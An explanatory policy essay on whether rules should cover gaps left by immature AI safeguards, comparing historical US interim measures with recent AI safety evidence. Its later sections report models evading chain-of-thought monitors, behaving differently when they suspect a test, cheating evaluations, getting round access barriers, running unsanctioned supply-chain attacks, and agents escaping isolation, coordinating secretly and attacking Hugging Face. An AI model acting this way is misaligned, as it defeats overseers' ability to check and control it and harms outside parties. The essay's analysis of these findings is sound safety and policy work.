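# Whether policy should compensate for immature technical safety methods during a technology transition

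## What it means for policy to compensate for an unfinished safeguard

When a technology grows more powerful faster than engineers learn to make it safe, governments have to decide whether rules, restrictions or social protections should cover the gap until the engineering catches up. They have faced this decision with many technologies. The main case today is advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because companies are building systems whose behaviour they sometimes fail to control, and some of the people who run those companies now say so.

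### Technical safeguards and what makes one immature

A technical safeguard is a method, built into a system or its operation, that lowers the risk of harm. An example is the interlock that keeps a lift from moving while its doors are open, as opposed to a law that limits how many people may ride in it. Five kinds of technical safeguard come up most often in the AI debate.

Alignment training adjusts a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, usually by rewarding answers that people prefer or that follow a written set of principles. The model has to generalise from a finite set of examples. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes how this goes wrong, for instance when a model learns to collect the reward without doing what the developers wanted.

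Evaluation before release means giving a model test tasks to find out what harm it could do and how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that such tests have become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person or a second model can monitor it for signs of deception. This method has a known weakness, according to studies Großmann cites: developers who train a model against such a monitor may teach the model to hide those signs.

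Interpretability is the attempt to read a model's internal computations as well as its output. If it worked fully, developers would no longer have to trust the model's written reasoning, but for now it gives them partial signals to use alongside other checks.

Containment keeps a model inside a closed environment, and security prevents the theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In July 2026, containment failed at OpenAI when models under test broke out and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

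Developers stack these methods so that one can catch what another misses. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. Stacking helps only to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons. A model that hides its aims from the monitor may well hide them during the pre-release test too, in which case both layers would miss the problem.

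A safeguard is immature if nobody has yet shown that it works at the level of capability and risk where people need it. The same monitor can therefore be mature for a chatbot that answers questions about train times but immature for an agent that works unattended for days with access to a bank's servers.

A safeguard is immature when the evidence for it is not yet good enough for the risk at hand. Every safeguard fails sometimes, so imperfection alone does not make one immature. For AI, there may never be a general guarantee. Großmann collects mathematical results which imply that, for sufficiently general programs, no procedure can always decide whether a system meets an alignment requirement on every possible input. He grants that these are worst-case results and that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. A government that defined "ready" as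 "proven safe in all circumstances" would therefore wait for ever.

An interim measure is a policy that aims to reduce a risk until the technical safeguard against it is ready. It should state an exit condition, which is the finding or date that will end it. Without an exit condition, people cannot tell the measure from a permanent rule.

Großmann would object to the word "interim", because he thinks aligned systems can still do damage through their interactions with each other and with institutions, so political measures must accompany technical ones indefinitely. He criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants AI development stopped, for treating alignment as something people solve once, after which development can resume. He is right about some policies, such as support for workers who lose their jobs to AI, which would still be needed after a monitor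 passed its test. But a measure compensates for a missing safeguard only if a working safeguard would make it unnecessary, so policies like worker support belong in a separate category.

### Four responses to a missing safeguard

Suppose a company plans to release, in six months, an AI agent that manages hospital computer networks. The company's main protection against sabotage by the agent is a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning. Nobody has tested whether the monitor catches an agent that conceals what it is doing. The government can respond in four ways.

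| Response | What the government does | Month six, if the monitor is still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the same risk by other means | Lets the agent propose changes but requires a technician to approve each one, until the monitor catches an agreed share of planted sabotage attempts | Hospitals get a slower product, and technicians do the monitor's job |
| Demand the safeguard by a date | Forbids sale from month six unless the monitor has passed that test | The company misses its launch, or the government gives way |
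| Pay for its development | Funds a laboratory that builds the test and improves the monitor | The agent goes on sale with whatever protection the company has |
| Accept the risk | Allows the launch and publishes its reasons | The agent goes on sale, and hospitals get the full benefit and the full exposure |

Strictly speaking, only the technicians are an interim measure, because they lower the risk of sabotage while the monitor is unfinished. If no available method can pass the test yet, the deadline is a technology-forcing rule, meaning that the government requires a level of safety no method can provide so that somebody will develop one that can. If the monitor still fails when the deadline arrives, enforcing the ban keeps the agent out of hospitals and protects them in the meantime, much as an ordinary restriction would.

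Funding research may shorten the wait for a safeguard, but it protects nobody in the meantime, which is easy to overlook because a research budget looks like action. Accepting the risk may be correct even though it looks like inaction, for example if the agent would prevent more deaths in six months than sabotage could plausibly cause. But it is neglect if nobody has made that comparison. Governments can also combine responses. The technicians and the laboratory are a natural combination because the technicians are needed only until the laboratory gets its result.

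The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a related distinction. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) separates safety progress (the ability to develop new capabilities safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast the danger) and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when safety requires it). Money pays for work on the first two. Restraint is one of the other ways to reduce the risk, and unlike most of them, it also gives researchers more time to finish the safeguard.

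Carlsmith argues that people who would accept the risk in every case are planning to die in some of them, if they admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down. The argument applies only to people who accept that premise. It also doesn't establish that a real slowdown would go well, and Carlsmith himself worries that an international one could concentrate power or give an advantage to authoritarian governments.

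Companies' own plans depend heavily on the safeguard working. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, a 2026 paper on those plans, criticises them for implicitly assuming that prevention will succeed, when even prevention that is about 99% reliable is unlikely to contain every failure in a complex society. If so, preparing for failures falls largely to someone other than the developer.

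### How the dispute over AI developed

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Carlsmith points out that it comes from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments a means of control that they lack over algorithms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so older models lose the label as newer ones surpass them.

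Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, in its full form without human involvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that it has begun in a partial form and is the main driver of a drastic acceleration since about the summer of 2026. The worry for safeguards is that each new generation of models could arrive before anyone has finished testing the methods meant for the last.

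The public argument ran as follows.

- March 2023: an open letter, whose signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, as The Indian Express recounts.
- 2023 to 2025: AI companies began to publish safety frameworks, often built on if-then commitments (promises to adopt a stated safeguard, or stop, once a model reaches a stated capability), and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.
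- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.
- 28 July 2026: employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development.
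- 12 September 2026: Amodei called for pacing, which is deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting all development.
- 30 November 2026: in a second essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation, speed limits on recursive self-improvement among them.

The exit conditions differ widely. The 2023 letter set a minimum period, while the 2025 statement required a finding and a degree of public consent. Amodei wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken adequate time to align and safeguard their models. The July 2026 employees named no exit condition and did not need one, because they were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

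### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The letter had 1,134 signatories on the day it appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 a week later. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

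*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints the short letter. The signatories say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and society may need the option to gain time. But no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

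In the hospital example, the signatories want the government to make sure that technicians exist and that every hospital would have to use them on the same day, but they are not asking for the technicians themselves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to wanted only the ability to slow down at some point with a third party's support, not a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

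One signatory, a Google DeepMind researcher who goes by Xerxes, gave a reason that could also define an immature safeguard. He wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

By a rough count that thezvi reproduces, using headcounts from LinkedIn, the letter's signatories were about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nearly 10% of Anthropic's. Senior staff were more likely to sign. Most signatories stand to gain from fast development, so policymakers should give their worry more weight than the same worry from a rival or a long-standing critic. But the letter shows what insiders expect and fear, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of how close automation is.

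Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, break the letter into three claims that a reader can doubt separately: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to slow down is a good way to address those risks. They find the evidence unclear on how much automation will speed up progress, but they still favour preparing now, through policies that would have few downsides if the fears prove exaggerated.

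Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized the letter from the opposite side. He objected that the phrase "emerging risks" covers both today's break-outs and human extinction. He also argued that security measures would be useless against machines that had really begun to improve themselves. If he is right about that, the time gained would go into safeguards that could not stop such machines.

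Some politicians wanted more than an option. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US Congress, backed the letter and called for mandatory rules. A month later, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws warned in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that much of the country's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers cannot reliably keep their models from going rogue.

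Supporters of a slowdown differ on how to use the time. Amodei wants it mainly for alignment research and better safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of giving society time to "harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Society can harden, for instance by repairing vulnerable software, even if alignment research makes no progress.

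Anyone who makes or judges such a policy needs to answer three questions. The first is whether policy should compensate for the missing safeguard at all, given the measure's drawbacks and the harm that could occur without it. The second is how that answer changes when nobody knows whether the safeguard will take six months or thirty years, or whether it will ever arrive. Bengio and colleagues call part of this difficulty the "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. If policy should compensate, the third question is whether to slow development, require proof of safety before release, or limit the damage a system can do once it is in use.

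## How earlier interim measures turned out

Governments faced these questions with other technologies long before AI, and five American cases are old enough to show how the interim measures turned out. In all five, people acted before anyone had a working method for controlling the hazard. Two of the cases are technology-forcing rules for car exhaust. The other three are restrictions, two on nuclear reactors and one on gene splicing.

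### Distance in place of reactor containment

The earliest American reactors had no containment building, the sealed shell that holds radioactive material in after an accident. The government's Reactor Safeguard Committee made up for the missing shell with empty land. By 1948, according to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, the committee had this rule of thumb:

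*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

*R* is the radius in miles of the exclusion area, the land around the reactor that its operator had to control. *P* is the reactor's thermal power (the heat it produces) in kilowatts.

The committee based its rule on the worst accident it could postulate, in which half of the fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, escape and spread in a cloud. It accepted that a person at the edge of the exclusion area would then receive 300 roentgens, an extremely severe dose. Neighbours could therefore still be harmed even under this rule, which Mazuzan and Walker call extremely conservative.

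The required radius grew with the square root of a reactor's thermal power. A small reactor with a thermal power of 10 megawatts needed a radius of one mile. A plant that delivers 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, 300 times as much, so it would need a radius of about 17 miles and a circle of some 940 square miles. Electricity companies could not accept that. They wanted plants close to their customers because power lines are expensive.

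Engineers then built the missing safeguard, a containment structure around the reactor. In the early 1950s General Electric's designers enclosed a reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel structure, and Argonne National Laboratory enclosed one near Chicago in gas-tight concrete. After 1957 nearly every new American power reactor had a containment building, and regulators allowed smaller exclusion distances. By the 1948 formula, the Dresden plant in Illinois (630 megawatts thermal) would have needed an exclusion radius of 7.9 miles, but it had half a mile. Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City, would have needed 7.6 miles but had 0.3, which regulators accepted because the plant had a double containment.

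Containment reduced the need for distance less than those figures suggest. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued criteria for choosing sites. Its sample calculation for a plant of 1,000 electrical megawatts gave an exclusion radius of only one mile. But it also gave a zone extending to 16.5 miles in which the population had to be small enough to protect in an emergency, and a distance of 21.5 miles to the nearest town of more than about 25,000 people. The restricted area was therefore almost as large as the old 17-mile circle, though people could now live in most of it.

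The criteria were described in their own text as "an interim measure until the state of the art allows more definitive standards", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of the years 1963 to 1971. That wording included no date and no test for deciding when the state of the art had advanced far enough. Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, soon tested how much room this left by applying in December 1962 to build a 1,000-megawatt plant in Queens. The plot measured 675 by 550 feet, and five million people were within five miles of it by day. The company had good reason to want the plant there, since it put the cost of transmission lines in the city at $3 million a mile. The AEC eventually kept reactors out of densely populated cities, but it never adopted a formal rule or specified exactly how close to a city a reactor could be.

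Officials had argued for years about whether to publish numbers. The AEC's expert advisers feared that figures nobody could prove would look certain and then become hard to change. Industry agreed, and Titus LeClair of Commonwealth Edison, which owned Dresden, pointed out that his plant was large by 1959 standards but would look small next to a 500-megawatt one. Clifford Beck, who led the drafting, thought strict numbers would instead make companies try to "beat the system" by proving that their own reactors deserved better.

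Beck had the better argument, at least for interim measures. Companies have a reason to develop a safeguard if demonstrating it loosens a restriction, as with Indian Point's double containment. Unwritten standards also hurt applicants. Jamestown, New York, lost a planned reactor because of site requirements that, its officials complained, had not existed when they began talking to the AEC.

Sometimes the AEC accepted the risk. In 1956 its commissioners voted three to one to let a consortium start building an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo, although its expert advisers had found too little information to say the reactor could run there safely. The permit required the open safety questions to be answered before the reactor operated. A shorter history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributes the choice to the AEC's double role as promoter and regulator of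 nuclear power. Officials, it says, found it easier to assume that the safety problems would be solved than that anyone would build the reactors.

### Containment rules for recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA research joins genes from different organisms and inserts them into a host, often a bacterium. In 1974, scientists in the field worried that an altered organism might escape and do harm. They lacked tested hosts that would be unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, a safeguard called biological containment. So they asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments until an international meeting could consider the hazards.

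That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, and research resumed under recommended precautions. The pause had lasted less than a year. Its organisers had chosen a condition for ending it that they could meet themselves, by holding a conference.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, took the next step. On 23 June 1976 it issued rules for the work it paid for, and they were stricter than Asilomar's, according to its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). The rules gave each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment, according to Bernard Talbot, an NIH official. The physical levels ran from P1, ordinary laboratory precautions, to P4, an ultra-secure laboratory, and the potentially most dangerous experiments remained banned, Time's *Doomsday* reported.

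The NIH loosened these rules in stages. A revised version took effect in January 1979. A year later the agency lowered the physical requirements for some experiments with E. coli K-12, a laboratory strain used in about 80% of all studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The NIH made further revisions but still kept the rules mandatory in 1982. The NIH's director decided on each change after public comment and an open session of an advisory committee. The agency had added six non-biologists to that committee in December 1978.

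Talbot could still describe the risks as hypothetical after several years of research under the rules. That probably did as much to loosen the rules as any improvement in the safeguards, so an interim measure can also end because the danger looks smaller than people feared. The absence of a disaster does not show whether the rules prevented one or there was nothing to prevent.

The rules mainly burdened researchers, who had to postpone experiments or move them into more secure laboratories. Two new P4 laboratories were still unfinished when Time wrote about them the year after the rules came out. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, estimated that the controversy took up a third to a half of his working hours between 1976 and 1978, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Scientists with other funding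 did not have to follow the rules, and in July 1976 two senators, Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy, urged President Ford to look for ways to make everyone comply.

### Exhaust limits that no car could meet

The 1970 Clean Air Act required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by at least 90% from 1970 levels in cars of the 1975 model year. It required the same percentage cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. *Milestones*, an official timeline, lists the limits as 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. No manufacturer could meet them, and Time wrote in 1973 that Congress had tried "to legislate into being technology that did not exist".

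Carmakers turned to the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that changes pollutants into less harmful gases. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* describes how they worked on it with suppliers such as Corning and Engelhard. Engelhard found that converters would last if the petrol contained no lead, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to order petrol stations to stock unleaded fuel before carmakers could comply.

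Carmakers meanwhile tried to weaken or delay the law. Lee Iacocca of Ford said in 1970 that the bill could stop car production. A General Motors vice-president told Congress in 1972 that fitting converters to all its cars in 1975 might conceivably halt all the company's production, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, which collects such warnings.

The Act let the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, suspend the limits for one year. He did so in April 1973, after a federal court sent the question back to him, but he set weaker interim standards for 1975. Congress then postponed the full limits several more times, eventually to 1981, and relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides.

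Carmakers installed converters in American cars from the 1975 model year, and production did not stop. The companies' dire warnings were therefore wrong, although they were right that they would miss the original date. A regulator would have dropped the rule if it had believed everything they said, and would have had to ban most new cars in 1975 if it had believed none of it.

The delay meant about six years of dirtier air than Congress had promised. Enforcement on time would also have had drawbacks, which became more prominent during the recession. A 1975 article in the Congressional Record describes EPA officials weighing public health against fuel economy, car prices and the survival of an industry that made up 16% of gross national product.

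### California's quota for electric cars

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, required the seven largest car manufacturers to make zero-emission vehicles, which at the time meant battery cars, 2% of the cars they produced for sale in the state from 1998. The share was to rise to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003, for nearly all manufacturers. The aim was to reduce smog, and Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) notes that greenhouse gases were not yet the reason.

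Batteries improved more slowly than the board had expected, and it retreated step by step:

- In 1996 it dropped the 2% and 5% stages but kept the 10% for 2003, according to *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004).
- In 1998 it began to give partial credit for extremely clean cars that still burned fuel.
- In January 2001 it voted to keep the mandate but required only 4,450 to 15,450 electric cars from 2003, depending on type, as Automotive Fleet's *CARB Holds Firm to its Zero-Emission Vehicle Rules* (2001) reported.
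- By October 2001 it had cut the requirement for 2003 to 2% of sales, because batteries were still too expensive and performed too poorly, according to WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001).

The exhaust limits of 1970 had fared better, mostly because of the technology. A converter is one extra part in an otherwise ordinary car. An electric car needed a cheap battery that drivers would accept, and a regulator cannot create demand for the cars it requires companies to offer. The board listed market demand among its worries in *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions*, which upheld the mandate.

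The mandate still had some effect. According to Legal Planet, it may have prompted General Motors to build the EV1, a pioneering electric car. The partial credits also directed manufacturers towards something they could make, and the 2001 version required 100,000 other very clean vehicles in 2003. In 2012, California set the programme a new long-term goal of 1.5 million zero-emission vehicles by 2025. Batteries had improved a great deal by then, but it is hard to say how much the 1990 mandate contributed.

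Each retreat probably also made the next deadline less believable. A manufacturer that had spent heavily to meet the 1998 requirement would have done worse than one that waited for the board to give way.

### California's bar on new reactors

Used reactor fuel stays dangerously radioactive for many thousands of years, and in 1976 the United States had nowhere to put it permanently. California's legislature therefore barred new nuclear plants until the state's Energy Commission finds that a means of permanent disposal exists. The laws also set conditions on reprocessing technology and on temporary storage for each plant's used fuel.

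The power company Pacific Gas and Electric challenged the bar, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. The Court reasoned that only the federal government may judge whether a reactor is safe, but a state may judge whether it makes economic sense, and a plant with no disposal site for its waste could run up unknown costs. *AB 2647* (2026), by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, explains that the Energy Commission has not since found that anyone has demonstrated a technology for disposing of the waste.

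The federal government was supposed to begin taking used nuclear fuel in 1998. Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but legal and technical problems, poor management and rising costs hampered the programme. *California Dems push Congress on nuclear waste* (E&E News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 two members of Congress from California were still complaining that their colleagues avoided the question.

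Legislators have tried to repeal or amend the bar since at least 2008. The latest attempt began as a bill to exempt advanced reactors (American Nuclear Society, *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium*), but it was much milder by the time it became law on 30 September 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026), the Energy Commission must assess by 1 January 2028 whether new nuclear plants could help meet the state's electricity needs at reasonable cost. The act only adds a section to the existing code, so the bar still stands after fifty years.

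New Jersey had a comparable law from 1973, and its governor's office said the law's waste standard "cannot be met". In 2026 the state replaced that standard. Its environment department may now approve a plant if the plant's waste storage meets existing federal rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*. Kaufman's *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium* reports that New Jersey was the sixth state in a decade to fully repeal its ban.

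California's bar may have left it with less low-carbon electricity, though nobody knows how many reactors companies would have built there. Its only working nuclear station, Diablo Canyon, supplies just under 9% of the state's own generation and is due to close by 2030. The sponsor of the 2026 act says the bar also led state agencies to leave new nuclear power out of their 2021 models of how to reach a carbon-free grid. If she is right, the state lacked information it needed to judge whether the bar was still worth keeping.

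### Comparing the five

| Case | Missing safeguard | What policy did | What was to end or ease it | What happened | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor siting, from 1948 | Containment building | Kept people at a distance | Better engineering, with no stated test | Exclusion areas shrank from miles to fractions of a mile | Land and power lines |
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Tested biological containment | Pause, then graded laboratory rules | A conference, then regular revision | Pause ended in under a year; rules loosened from 1979 | Delayed research |
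| Clean Air Act, 1970 | Exhaust technology good enough for a 90% cut | Set a deadline, then interim limits | Carmakers meeting the full limits, due in 1975 | Converters from 1975; full limits put off to 1981 | Years of extra pollution; dearer cars |
| Electric-car quota, 1990 | Cheap, capable batteries | Set rising sales quotas from 1998 | Carmakers meeting the 10% quota in 2003 | Repeated cuts, with credit for other clean cars | Lost credibility; wasted effort by early movers |
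| California reactor bar, 1976 | Permanent waste disposal | Barred new plants | A state finding that disposal exists | Still in force in 2026 | Possible loss of low-carbon power |

How long each restriction lasted depended largely on its exit condition, and above all on who could fulfil it. The Asilomar scientists could hold their own conference, and a reactor company could build its own containment. A company that wants to build a reactor in California cannot fulfil the waste condition, because only the federal government can open a repository, and it bears little of the cost of California going without new plants. Similarly, no AI company can by itself produce the broad scientific agreement that the 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for.

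The NIH's rules suggest a way to avoid this. They had no end date either, but they came with a procedure for changing them, which the NIH used repeatedly as evidence accumulated. California's legislators wrote their condition into a statute without requiring a review by any date.

Some safeguards arrive very late, and some may never arrive. Writing a waste condition into law in 1976 was reasonable, since the federal government itself later undertook to accept used fuel by 1998. Whether the resulting bar on new reactors has failed is also debatable. It has kept new reactors from adding to the waste and preserved the option of building them later, which is worth something if the technology improves. People who think it wrong to produce waste that nobody can dispose of would say the bar worked as intended.

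These five cases do not establish how often interim measures succeed. One bar lasted fifty years, but that does not mean one in five interim measures will last that long. The cases were selected, all come from one country, and historians know them well partly because people fought over them. The list omits interim measures that ended without a quarrel and dangers that governments ignored.

The regulators also had an easier job than they would with AI. The NIH could attach conditions to its grants, the AEC licensed every private reactor, and California's first electric-car quotas applied to seven companies. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves, as they did at Asilomar, but that commercial rivals such as today's AI companies rarely do. That is a good argument against relying on a voluntary pause, but a weaker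 one against legislation, because competing carmakers did cut pollution once a law covered all of them. However, that law could reach every car sold in the United States, wherever its maker was based, whereas an American law cannot easily reach an AI model that a foreign company trains and uses abroad.

Speed may be the biggest difference between these earlier cases and AI. By 1970 the AEC took more than eighteen months on average to process a construction permit application, and the reactor still had to be built. AI companies now release several generations of models in that time. The earlier regulators could also recover from their mistakes, which might not be possible with AI. When California overestimated how quickly batteries would improve, the state got dirtier air than it had planned and the board rewrote the rule.

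## Judging whether a safeguard is ready and how soon it could be

Governments that write rules for AI face a harder forecast than California's regulators did with batteries, because there is no agreed way to measure how reliably a model stays aligned, whereas a battery's range is easy to measure. It therefore helps to assess how far a safeguard is from ready now before asking when it will be ready. Four questions cover most of that assessment.

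1. Does the method work on present systems?
2. Has someone independent measured how often it fails? Developers know their systems best, but they also earn money by releasing them.
3. Is there reason to expect it to hold on stronger systems? A test result describes the model that took the test, and developers replace their models every few months.
4. Does it fail together with the other safeguards? If so, it adds less protection than its own failure rate suggests.

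The higher the stakes, the better the answers have to be.

### Whether the methods work on present systems

The best-documented case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), alignment training worked better on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents, and a monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73.

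Astra's rate is about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks, so a company whose agents ran a million such tasks a day would get more than 600 serious flags daily. OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from what customers do with the model.

The models failed more often in tougher tests. When OpenAI gave them tasks with a barrier, such as a message denying access, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had removed the controls that normally surround the model.

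Monitoring got worse over the same period. OpenAI found a substantial decrease in how much Astra's written reasoning reveals. The model writes less reasoning, sometimes none, and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. It can also do more without writing any reasoning.

OpenAI also tested how well the models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. On reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. A model that can change its reasoning when instructed might also be able to change it to mislead a monitor. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded.

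The monitors still have some use. Astra evaded them mostly when OpenAI instructed it to, and monitors that could see its actions as well as its reasoning did much better at detecting sabotage. In one set of tests, a monitor tuned to raise the alarm easily caught almost all the sabotage.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents the decline in monitorability alongside the claim that Astra is better aligned, which the company gave as its reason for releasing it. In effect, OpenAI treated better alignment as compensation for weaker monitorability. This argument is reasonable as long as the alignment tests can be trusted, but there is a specific reason to doubt them.

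### Tests that the model recognises

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. In the replayed coding tasks, the possibility of a test came up in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks much more often in its own scenarios. They appeared in 50.6% of samples at Astra's highest reasoning setting. One setting lower, they appeared in 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but it did not consider this substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, partly because it had only three days to test it.

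OpenAI checked whether Astra did well on the alignment tests because it recognized them as tests. After OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The check is useful, but it misses tasks where a model suspected a test without writing that down, and Astra writes down less than Sol did. The decline in monitorability therefore also makes the alignment tests harder to interpret, which matters for any rule that ties a model's release to passing them.

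### What outsiders have measured

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, tested Astra before its release. It gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in which simulated internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra's unrequested actions included creating fake identities and inserting harmful code into software that other people use. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

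Other AI models simulated every system that Astra attacked, so nobody was harmed. AISI had also switched off the classifiers, which are separate filters meant to block this kind of activity. The 29.2% is therefore a failure rate for alignment training alone, whereas customers use the model with the filters on.

The result also depends heavily on the instructions. In figures that AISI supplied for OpenAI's system card, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clear instructions evidently help, but people often give agents unclear ones. Astra often asked for permission, which the earlier models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply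 was probably automated.

The two models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within bounds. The company planted an off-limits target in extremely difficult hacking exercises. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

Both results can be correct. OpenAI developed its test after the Hugging Face incident. It says it did not build training exercises to match the test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in training. Astra may therefore have learned to avoid familiar kinds of violation without learning to respect boundaries in general. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes roughly this argument and calls the approach whack-a-mole. Part of the post's evidence is weak, because it claims that minor misbehaviour was almost exactly as common as before, while OpenAI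 reports minor flags on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. The argument would still explain why Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulations.

AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its findings. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and if it attacks only when it correctly suspects this, the 29.2% figure is a much weaker guide to how it would behave in real life. However, models in earlier incidents wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

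AISI has also had a failure outside simulation. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol with its classifiers off. It contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it.

Cheating on a smaller scale is common. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of AISI's test runs. The rate did not fall steadily across OpenAI's three models. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%.

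### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large cybersecurity test with AI agents that were each supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

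The agents were mostly trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade them. Many had tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to solve honestly. In about 7% of the transcripts it examined, METR also found false entries that agents had created deliberately. These entries were small, and the ones investigators saw were easy to notice. An unreleased OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and Sol for roughly 5%.

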